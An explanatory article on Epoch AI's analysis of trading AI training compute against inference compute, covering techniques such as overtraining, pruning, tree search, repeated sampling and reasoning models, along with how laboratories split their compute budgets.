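# Trading Off Training and Inference Compute: Epoch AI's 2023 Analysis

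## What is the trade-off, and why would a developer make it?

Training compute is the computation used to produce an AI model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model each time someone gives it a task. Researchers measure both in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the numbers inside the model. Most early research on scaling looked at training compute, because a model's performance rises fairly predictably with it. Forecasters, and later some lawmakers, came to treat training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do.

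Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for a model's capability. A user who pays for many attempts at a hard problem and keeps the best one gets better results from the same model. A developer can also spend more on training to get a smaller model that performs equally well and costs less to run. Within limits, one kind of compute can therefore replace the other. In July 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, examined five techniques for making this exchange in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They estimated how much of one kind of compute each technique could save and how much more of the other it would require.

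### What training costs and what running costs

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with N parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) performs about 2N FLOP to process one token, since it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training requires this computation, called the forward pass, plus a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many FLOP. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens.

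OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formulas give 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for the training run and 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for one token of output, which Epoch rounds to 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10¹¹. Training therefore took about as much compute as a trillion inferences, where an inference is the generation of a single token. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand times more compute than one inference, which is still only about a billionth of the training run.

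From figures like these, Villalobos and Atkinson derived a rule of thumb that one inference takes about the square root of the compute used in training. For GPT-3 the square root is 5.5 × 10¹¹, which is within a factor of two of the actual inference compute, but they warned that the rule is less accurate for other models. The rule fits the formulas because developers who build a bigger model usually train it on more data as well. If D grows in proportion to N, training compute grows with N² while compute per token grows only with N, so a training run with 100 times the compute produces a model that needs ten times the compute to run.

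The total over a model's life, though, depends on how many people use it. "Trading Off Training and Inference Compute" gives the example of 300 million users who each send one 1,000-token query a day for a year, which comes to about 110 trillion tokens. A model of GPT-3's size would need about 3.5 trillion training tokens to be compute-optimal, meaning that its size and data give the best performance for its training budget. Each training token takes three times as much compute as a token in use, so training is equivalent to 10.5 trillion tokens of use, and a year of queries takes about ten times as much compute as the training run. Some real evidence also supported this pattern. At Google's data centres, inference made up 60% of machine-learning compute spending over three sampled weeks in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In July 2023, OpenAI was still rationing GPT-4 even to paying ChatGPT customers.

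### The curve of constant performance

The trade-off can be shown on a chart with training compute on one axis and inference compute per task on the other. Each step along either axis is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). A constant-performance curve connects all the combinations that give the same performance. Moving along it changes how much a developer spends on compute without changing the quality of the answers.

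The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of one kind of compute that a developer must add to save one OOM of the other. Chinchilla is a compute-optimal language model that DeepMind built in 2022. Matching it with a model that uses a tenth of the inference compute would take about 100 times as much training compute, a rate of 2 to 1. AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, writes many candidate programs and filters them. Matching its results with a tenth of the training compute takes 1.5 OOM more inference compute, or about 32 times as much.

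These rates get worse towards the ends of the curve, where each further saving in one kind of compute requires a larger increase in the other. Epoch AI defines the technique's span as the part of the curve where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1. At that rate, saving another factor of ten in one kind of compute would take a million times more of the other.

How much compute can be traded, and at what rate, varies by technique and task, and Villalobos and Atkinson declined to give one precise figure. Their rule of thumb is that a single technique saves about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of either kind of compute for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. Combining techniques saves 2 to 3 OOM. In at least some cases, two techniques together saved as much as the sum of their separate savings, but they thought this unusual because techniques that work by the same mechanism interfere with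 each other. For tasks where a computer can check an answer with little compute, such as formal proofs, they estimated that 6 OOM of extra inference could replace 3 OOM of training. These estimates rest on a handful of case studies and on judgement about how far they generalise. If the upper figures are right, the savings are large, since 2 OOM is roughly the gap in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

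### Why the authors expected public models to be cheap to run

The best point on the trade-off curve depends on how often the developer will run the model. A laboratory that only wants to measure what a model can do will run it relatively few times, so training accounts for most of the cost and reducing inference compute saves little. A company that serves millions of people pays for inference on every query, so savings per query add up. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models fit this reasoning. Meta trained them on one to two trillion tokens, far more than the compute-optimal amount for their size, which improved their performance while keeping them small and cheap to run.

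Epoch AI placed models of the GPT-3 and Chinchilla generation near the middle of the combined trade-off. Their developers had not overtrained or pruned them (pruning deletes parameters that contribute little), so their inference compute could still be reduced. The developers also did not have the models reason in written steps or search among answers, so using more inference compute could still improve performance. Epoch knew less about GPT-4, but guessed that commercial pressure had pushed it towards the low-inference end.

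If so, the public version of a model is not the strongest its developer could run. The company can spend ten or a hundred times more per task running the same model for its own staff or a few customers, though it could never afford to do so for everyone. This possibility made the analysis relevant to laws that classify models by training compute.

### How to split a compute budget

Heavy use gives a developer a reason to train with more compute in order to reduce inference compute, but going too far raises the total. Suppose training in the 300-million-user example takes 1 unit of compute and a year of inference takes 10, for a total of 11. At Chinchilla's rate of 2 to 1, cutting inference by a factor of ten would raise training compute to 100 and the total to 101. If the same rate holds for a smaller change, tripling the training compute cuts inference by about 42% and lowers the total to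 8.8.

Ege Erdil worked out the general answer in 2024, in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Let T be the compute a developer spends on training and I the total it spends on inference, and suppose β OOM of training compute trade for α OOM of inference compute. Every point on the constant-performance curve then has the form (10^(−βt) T, 10^(αt) I) for some number t, where a positive t means less training and more inference. The total cost is

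C(t) = 10^(−βt) T + 10^(αt) I.

If the developer is already at the cheapest point, the cost must be at its minimum when t = 0, so its slope there must be zero. The slope at t = 0 is ln(10) × (αI − βT). Setting this to zero gives αI = βT, and so

T / (T + I) = α / (α + β).

With β = 1 and α = 1.45, the 2023 estimate for repeated sampling when answers are expensive to check, 1% more training compute saves about 1.45% of inference compute. Adding training lowers the total cost until 1% of the training cost equals 1.45% of the inference cost, which happens when training is 1.45/2.45, or about 59%, of the total.

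For the other techniques quantified in the 2023 table, the same calculation gives training shares between 37% (overtraining) and 67% (repeated sampling when checking takes little compute). Those figures use each technique's average rate over its whole span, whereas the rule strictly requires the rate at the developer's current position. Even so, no plausible rate gives a lopsided split. Erdil pointed out that for one side to be more than ten times the other, α would have to be above 10 or below 0.1 when β is 1. He concluded that laboratories should use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference. Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day was consistent with this, since generating a year's output at that pace takes about as much compute as training a model on 10 trillion tokens.

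The minimum is also very flat, so a developer has little reason to aim for an exact split. At α = 1.45, a developer who splits the budget evenly spends less than 2% more than necessary for the same performance, and one who puts 70% into training spends less than 3% more. There is a strong reason to avoid extreme splits, though, since a developer who puts 90% into inference spends about twice what it needs to.

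A later Epoch AI essay on returns to scale derives the same rule by maximizing output for a fixed compute budget. If twice as many running copies do twice as much work, and one order of magnitude of training compute (T) trades for c orders of magnitude of inference compute (I), then output is proportional to I × T^c. Output is largest when training's share of the budget is c/(1 + c), which is Erdil's formula with β = 1. Because better training makes each unit of inference produce more output, a developer who doubles both gets four times the output when c is 1. The essay estimates that c is around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty", and only over a few orders of magnitude.

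Erdil thought that if his conclusion failed, the most likely reason would be that developers had run out of trade-offs. A developer might have used every known method of saving on inference and still find that inference accounts for most of the cost. New methods could make further trade-offs possible. He also left out several complications: memory bandwidth may limit inference more than training, compute bought later is cheaper than compute bought now, and developers do not know in advance how much demand there will be for a model.

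### How laboratories divide their compute

Company accounts and estimates published in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents shown to investors. It did similar work for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market listings required detailed disclosure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported how the company split its compute between R&D and other uses in the first half of that year.

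| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under a third | over half | Downing |
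| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and MiniMax all fall within Erdil's factor of ten. Z.ai, at twenty to one, does not, but it had few customers to serve, with revenue of only $27 million in that half-year. The OpenAI figure for 2025 is uncertain. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, first reported the company's audited accounts. According to a Chinese summary of them, Yang Liang's *OpenAI财务数据* (2026), OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, a split of about 64 to 36. Those payments went to only one supplier, and cost of revenue is a loose measure of inference.

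A bigger difficulty is that research and development is not the same as T in the formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If only final runs count as training, OpenAI's training share for 2024 drops from 74% to about 21%. Neither figure is clearly right, because experiments improve the eventual model but a developer cannot trade them for inference at the rates measured in the 2023 analysis. Spending is also not a direct measure of FLOP, and Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

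The accounts also miss the inference that Microsoft, Amazon and Google run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that counting this would add roughly 25% to each developer's total compute. An even split at OpenAI would become about 40 to 60 in favour of inference. Erdil assumed that a developer can shift compute freely between uses, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control these chips, in which case it could not use them for research.

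Same-year accounts will also overstate training's share at a company that is growing fast. The formula compares a model's training with all the use that model later gets, while accounts compare training and use within one year, when much of the research is for models that will serve the next year's much larger demand. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Comparing OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 with the $6.05 billion it paid Microsoft under cost of revenue in 2025 lowers training's share from 74% to about 45%.

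## How does each technique exchange one kind of compute for the other?

The best split of a compute budget between training and inference depends on the exchange rate between them, which varies by technique. Villalobos and Atkinson list their estimates in a table, which Epoch AI reprinted in 2024. The table's span columns go up to the 6-to-1 limit.

| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Effect of increasing scale | Compute that developers could still add in 2023 |
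|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining ("varying scaling policy") | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | None | Training |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Span suddenly falls towards 0 near perfect performance | Mixed |
| Pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | Slightly larger span, better returns to training | Training |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Larger span | Inference |
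| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | None | Inference |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | Unknown | Inference |

The last column lists the kind of compute developers could still increase, either training, so that their models need less compute to run, or inference, to get better answers on each task.

The table's figures for overtraining differ from those in the paper's overview, which gives 2 OOM of training compute for 1 OOM of inference compute in Chinchilla's case. The table gives only 1.2 for 0.7. The overtraining formula helps to show which figure is sounder.

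### Overtraining

DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted the results of its training runs with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

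A developer who shrinks the model increases the second term, and has to add enough data to reduce the third by the same amount. Inference compute falls in proportion to N, while training compute follows the product 6ND. Write x for A/N^α and y for B/D^β. For a small change at constant loss, each 1% saved on inference raises training compute by r%, where

r = αx/(βy) − 1.

At the compute-optimal point r is zero, so the first small cut in model size takes almost no extra training compute. As the model shrinks, x grows and y has to fall, so r rises. It reaches 6, the end of the span, when αx = 7βy.

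The paper rounded its constants, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the more precise values α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849 from its source files. The following figures are calculated from those values, not reported by Villalobos and Atkinson. From the compute-optimal point to r = 6, the model shrinks by a factor of about 6 and the data grow by a factor of about 100, so training compute rises by 1.2 OOM and inference compute falls by 0.8 OOM. Excluding the stretch beside the optimum where r is below 1/6, in which inference compute falls with almost no increase in training compute, gives 1.2 and 0.7 OOM, exactly as in the table. The result depends only on α and β, not on the loss, which explains why the table lists no effect of scale.

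The 2-for-1 figure is harder to reproduce. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. With the same constants, a model a tenth of that size could match it with only 0.9 OOM more training compute, because these constants imply that Chinchilla was too big for its data, so part of the reduction in size requires no extra training compute. But Besiroglu and colleagues also found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. They refitted the formula to 240 data points reconstructed from a chart and got α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These constants give a span of 1.0 for 0.7. They also imply that no amount of data would let the smaller model match Chinchilla, because the penalty for its size alone exceeds Chinchilla's penalties for size and data combined. The corrected constants therefore roughly support the table's row but not the 2-for-1 figure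 in the prose.

These calculations apply the formula far from the roughly 20 tokens per parameter where DeepMind gathered most of its data. Sardana, Portes and colleagues tested that region in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave their smallest model up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others at most 1,000. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary runs predicted. Their fit to all the runs has lower exponents for both size and data, and repeating the calculation with those exponents gives a span of 1.6 for 1.1. That fit described their smallest model poorly, so the wider span is weak evidence that overtraining can go further than the table shows.

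Sardana and colleagues also calculated how small a model a developer should train, and on how much data. They minimised total compute, 6ND + 2N·D_inf, at a fixed loss, where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data, which cuts total compute by 28%. Smaller models can save a larger share of cost than of FLOP, because chips sit idle much of the time when they generate text one token at a time. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of the same quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one if chips run at 50% of their capacity in training and 1% when generating.

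Developers have since achieved much of this saving. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those the model uses for each token) grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Under the refitted constants, a model at that ratio is about a third the size of a compute-optimal model of equal quality and took about twice as much compute to train. This is roughly 0.5 of the available 0.7 OOM, so the table's last column is out of date for overtraining.

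### Tree search

Programs that play board games can look ahead before they move. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to identify promising moves and evaluate the positions they lead to. Each new position, or node, requires another run of the network, so a developer can set the inference compute by choosing the size of the tree.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the best measurement. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models followed the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, and varied in depth, width and length of training. Jones then had saved versions of the models for a 9 × 9 board play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. At constant playing strength, a tenfold increase in training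 compute cut the compute needed at play time by a factor of about 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The trade stops at a tree of one node, because no search remains to cut.

Jones was surprised that small amounts of compute spent during play could replace training so easily. He suggested that this is because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across every position that might come up.

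Training and search compute can hardly be traded for each other near perfect play. Each saved model's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its tree grew, rising and then levelling off. If an undertrained network levels off below the target, a bigger tree cannot make up for the missing training. A network that already plays almost perfectly without search has almost nothing to gain from it. The constant-performance curve therefore leaves little room for a trade, and the span in the table falls towards zero. Hex also suits search unusually well because the program can simulate every move exactly and determine for certain who has won, which is possible in few tasks for language models.

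### Pruning and chain of thought

To prune a network, a developer trains it, deletes the parameters with the smallest values, trains the rest again and repeats the cycle. The extra rounds of training produce a smaller network that takes less compute to run, trading training compute for inference compute at a rate of about 1 for 1. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that the maximum saving in inference compute grows by only 0.08 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of training compute, so pruning can cut inference compute by only a slightly larger factor in bigger models.

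Chain of thought works in the opposite direction. It uses more inference compute because the model generates extra tokens to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't quantify this tradeoff because in 2023 developers either used chain of thought or didn't, and without a setting to increase gradually, there was no curve to measure. Reasoning models later made it possible to measure such a curve.

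### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model's chance p of solving a problem on each attempt is 1%, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% with ten attempts, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. If p is 0.1%, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. Less training lowers p, and more attempts can make up for it, so the exchange rate depends on how fast p falls as training is reduced. The problems in a benchmark have very different values of p. Each tenfold increase in attempts makes another group of harder problems solvable, so the share of problems solved tends to rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

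AlphaCode shows this pattern in programming contests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples per problem. Successive tenfold increases in samples raised this to 23.9%, 28.2% and, with a million samples, 31.8%. The solve rate also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer can get the same improvement by increasing either training compute or the number of samples. The square-root rule suggests that a model trained with a tenth of the compute also needs about a third as much compute per sample. If so, the 1.5 OOM of extra inference compute that makes up for the smaller training run is enough for about 100 times as many samples.

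AlphaCode could submit only ten programs for each problem, so it ran every candidate on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. Its strongest version then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on new inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups. Some correct programs were never submitted. The solve rate rose more slowly at very high sample counts and stayed well below what perfect selection would have achieved. The table covers this situation in its row for expensive verification.

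With cheap verification, a developer can keep generating and checking samples until one passes. The table's rate for this case, 6 OOM of inference for 3 OOM of training, is worse than the 1.45 to 1 for expensive verification, but it holds over a much longer range. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the range to grow by a further 0.75 OOM for each OOM of training compute. They also thought that few economically important tasks would allow cheap verification, because it requires a concrete goal in a formal system. They named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

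In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the benefit remains without such a check. They separated coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, from the ability to pick out the right sample. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they used no automatic check. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, from 100 samples to 10,000, raised coverage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 79.8% to 95.3%, but the share of problems for which their selection methods picked a correct answer rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%.

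Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, stops improving after about 100 samples because each answer's share of the votes settles by then. A correct answer that appears once in every 100 attempts will lose to a more common wrong answer no matter how many samples are drawn. Brown and colleagues also tried a reward model, a model trained to score answers, but it did not reliably find the rare correct answers either.

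Repeated sampling cannot always replace missing training. The eight Pythia models, an open family trained on little code, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts. When Brown and colleagues held inference compute constant, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered more problems than the 70-billion one on three mathematical benchmarks, but the larger model was almost always better at contest programming. The amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute can therefore differ between tasks, even within one family of models.

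Automatic checks can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. If a check sometimes accepts bad code, drawing more samples raises the chance that a wrong answer passes. The 6-for-3 estimate is safest for formal proofs, where a proof checker examines every step.

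### Combining techniques

Two techniques combine best when they change different factors of inference compute. The inference compute for a problem is roughly 2N times the number of tokens the model processes across all its attempts, where N is the number of parameters. Overtraining and pruning reduce N, while repeated sampling and tree search change how often the model runs.

Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, give a reason to doubt that the savings from overtraining and pruning would add up. They found that the error of pruned networks follows a law in which width, depth and the degree of pruning are interchangeable. A large network with many parameters removed can therefore perform like a smaller one with fewer removed, so a developer who has overtrained a small model has already gained much of the saving that pruning offers. Villalobos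 and Atkinson expected little from combining the two for the same reason, but thought that overtraining and tree search would work well together. They set the ceiling at 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because a third technique will usually overlap with one of the first two.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied overtraining and repeated sampling together. One version of their Train-to-Test laws adds a term for the number of samples to the Chinchilla formula:

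L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

Here L measures how often all k samples fail. The developer looks for the best N, D and k within a training budget of 6ND and an inference budget of 2Nk, so a smaller model allows more attempts. Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on eight simple tasks. The best models under the fitted law were much smaller, and trained on much more data, than those under Chinchilla's rule.

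In direct comparisons at equal training and inference budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, scored 49.9%, and the Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. The inference budget allowed about 27 samples from the smaller model and 2 from the larger. A problem counted as solved if any sample was correct, so these scores apply only where checking answers takes little compute. Both models almost always failed on some tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%. The experiment shows that the two techniques work together, but it did not measure whether their spans can be added together.

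Roberts and colleagues then extended their forecasts to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest run in their data. Curves of this kind are unreliable even over much shorter extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other versions of the Chinchilla formula that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated these versions to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The results from small models are good evidence that developers who plan to sample repeatedly should overtrain, but they can't establish how much a frontier developer should overtrain.

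## Have reasoning models borne the estimate out?

The 2023 table gave no exchange rate for chain of thought. It became possible to measure one in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. o1 learned to write long chains of thought, in which it could catch an error or abandon a method that wasn't working.

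OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for RL, and also with the logarithm of the compute used for thinking. GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems. o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. Repeated sampling still helped a model that already reasoned at length, but going from 74% to 93% took about 1,000 times as much inference compute.

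Sampling helped more where a checker was available. A version of o1 trained for programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The contest's grader checked the programs, so the model didn't need a method for choosing among them.

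### What long reasoning is worth in training compute

Epoch AI compares such improvements with training using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pre-training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* introduced the measure in a survey of prompting methods, tools and other additions to finished models. Gains were typically between 5 and 30 on the relevant benchmarks. The one-off cost was always below 10% of the cost of pre-training, but a few methods increased inference costs up to a hundredfold.

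Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to o1 and its successors. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much as it actually used. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

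Epoch did not calculate the exchange rate from the Claude figures, but they allow a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended-thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. A gain equivalent to ten times the training compute therefore took 20 to 60 times as many tokens. By the square-root rule, an ordinary model with ten times the training compute would also use about three times as much compute per token. The difference in inference compute is therefore only a factor of 6 to 19, or 0.8 to 1.3 OOM of inference for 1 OOM of training.

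This calculation assumes that the whole gain came from longer answers. Epoch AI attributed about half of it to the reasoning training, and extended thinking alone gives a worse rate, between 1.5 and 2.1. These figures are compatible with the 2023 rule of thumb of somewhat more than 1 to 1, but they are too uncertain to test it closely. Epoch also had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

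Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined. They improved little on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. For tasks like these, longer reasoning replaces hardly any training.

### A test at equal total compute

Shortly before o1 came out, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran the first direct test of the exchange on language models. They asked whether a developer with more compute should train a larger model or let a small one work longer on each problem. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, takes M times as much compute both to train and to run. If the small model is to use the same total, the whole increase has to go into inference. Its inference compute then rises by a factor of

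M + 3(D_pretrain/D_inference)(M − 1),

where D_pretrain is the number of training tokens and D_inference the number of tokens the model would otherwise generate over its lifetime. The 3 is the ratio of training to inference compute per token. If the model gets little use, the compute saved on training goes to a small number of answers, so each can have a lot more. Under heavy use there is little extra for each answer.

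Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one about 14 times larger at three levels of use. The table gives the formula's results for M = 14. The last column shows the exchange rate at which the two models would perform equally well. This rate is calculated from the formula, not reported in their paper.

| Tokens generated per training token | Small model's inference compute, relative to its normal use | Relative to the larger model's | Break-even rate (OOM of inference per OOM of training) |
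|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times | 0.05 |

The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the problems came from the MATH benchmark. Snell and colleagues trained the model to revise its own answers, or paired it with a second model that scored each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty and chose the best way to use the extra compute at each level. This approach needed as little as a quarter of the compute used by sampling many answers and picking the best.

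With extra inference, the small model usually beat the larger one on easy and intermediate problems, and sometimes on harder ones when use was light. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, and its advantage grew with heavier use. The small model's losses don't contradict the 2023 estimate. At the estimated rate for repeated sampling with expensive verification, 1.45 to 1, it would need 46 times the larger model's inference compute, and even under the lightest use it had only 18 times. Its wins are more informative, because they mean the rate on those problems was better than 1.1 to 1. Extra inference barely helped on the hardest problems, so the rate there must be much worse.

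Two choices by Snell and colleagues probably favoured the small model. They did not count the compute for judging difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, and they used all the extra training compute for a larger model and none for more data. The dependence on difficulty has some theoretical support, though. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analysed a simplified mathematical model in which a reward selects among candidate answers. Drawing more candidates was better than adding training data if the reward was accurate and the task easy enough, and this advantage shrank as the task became harder.

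The company Essential AI looked for the same trade-off within a single training run in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). It gave school mathematics problems to versions of OLMo-2-32B, an open model, saved at different points in pre-training. Each problem came with a flawed chain of thought, followed by the word "Wait," to prompt the model to reconsider. Versions with more training used less inference compute to solve the same number of problems. Since every version has 32 billion parameters, the difference came entirely from the number of words they generated. Essential AI did not calculate an exchange rate, and it left out one version as an outlier, but the experiment shows that the trade-off exists before any reinforcement learning.

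The case for overtraining also seems to hold after later stages of training. Roberts and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on example answers, small, overtrained models were still the better choice for repeated sampling, although heavy overtraining made models harder to fine-tune.

### Evidence from public benchmarks

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the 2023 estimate on models from many developers. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models, and the training compute figures came from Epoch AI's database. Ruiloba Portilla grouped results on four benchmarks by training compute and number of tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while models trained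 with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOM and concludes that it agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million tokens is 14 times 111,300, which is 1.16 OOM, while 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25. The difference in FLOP is even smaller, because the models with less training compute also tend to use less compute per token. It is a factor of about 4.5, or 0.7 OOM, by the square-root rule. Both corrections are calculations from the published token counts, and the second is rough. The larger model in OpenAI's gpt-oss family, for example, took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller one but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. At that ratio, the difference would be 1.0 OOM.

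A rate between 0.7 and 1.0 looks better than the 2023 estimate, but the comparison probably overstates the effect of inference compute. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the models with more training averaged at most about 560 tokens per question, which leaves little room for long reasoning. The models with less training used up to 8,000. This suggests that reasoning models were catching up with larger models that answered directly. If so, some of the improvement came from reasoning training and newer methods. On a benchmark of reasoning about long documents, models with a tenth of the training compute also needed about ten times as many tokens.

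Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores in every group levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. On most benchmarks, the best score came at a higher token count in later groups, so the useful range of inference has grown. The improvement per additional token shows no consistent trend. Each curve combines different models, so a plateau may be partly because the models that generated the most tokens were not the best ones.

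The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them together and both have adjustable reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, which fits Snell and colleagues' finding that extra inference helps a small model least on problems far beyond its ability. However, each comparison uses only two effort settings per model.

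The wider dataset also has weaknesses. Developers of most closed models do not disclose their training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that errors in estimating it could change the exchange rate. The benchmarks mostly cover science and mathematics questions with checkable answers, and the data do not include repeated sampling.

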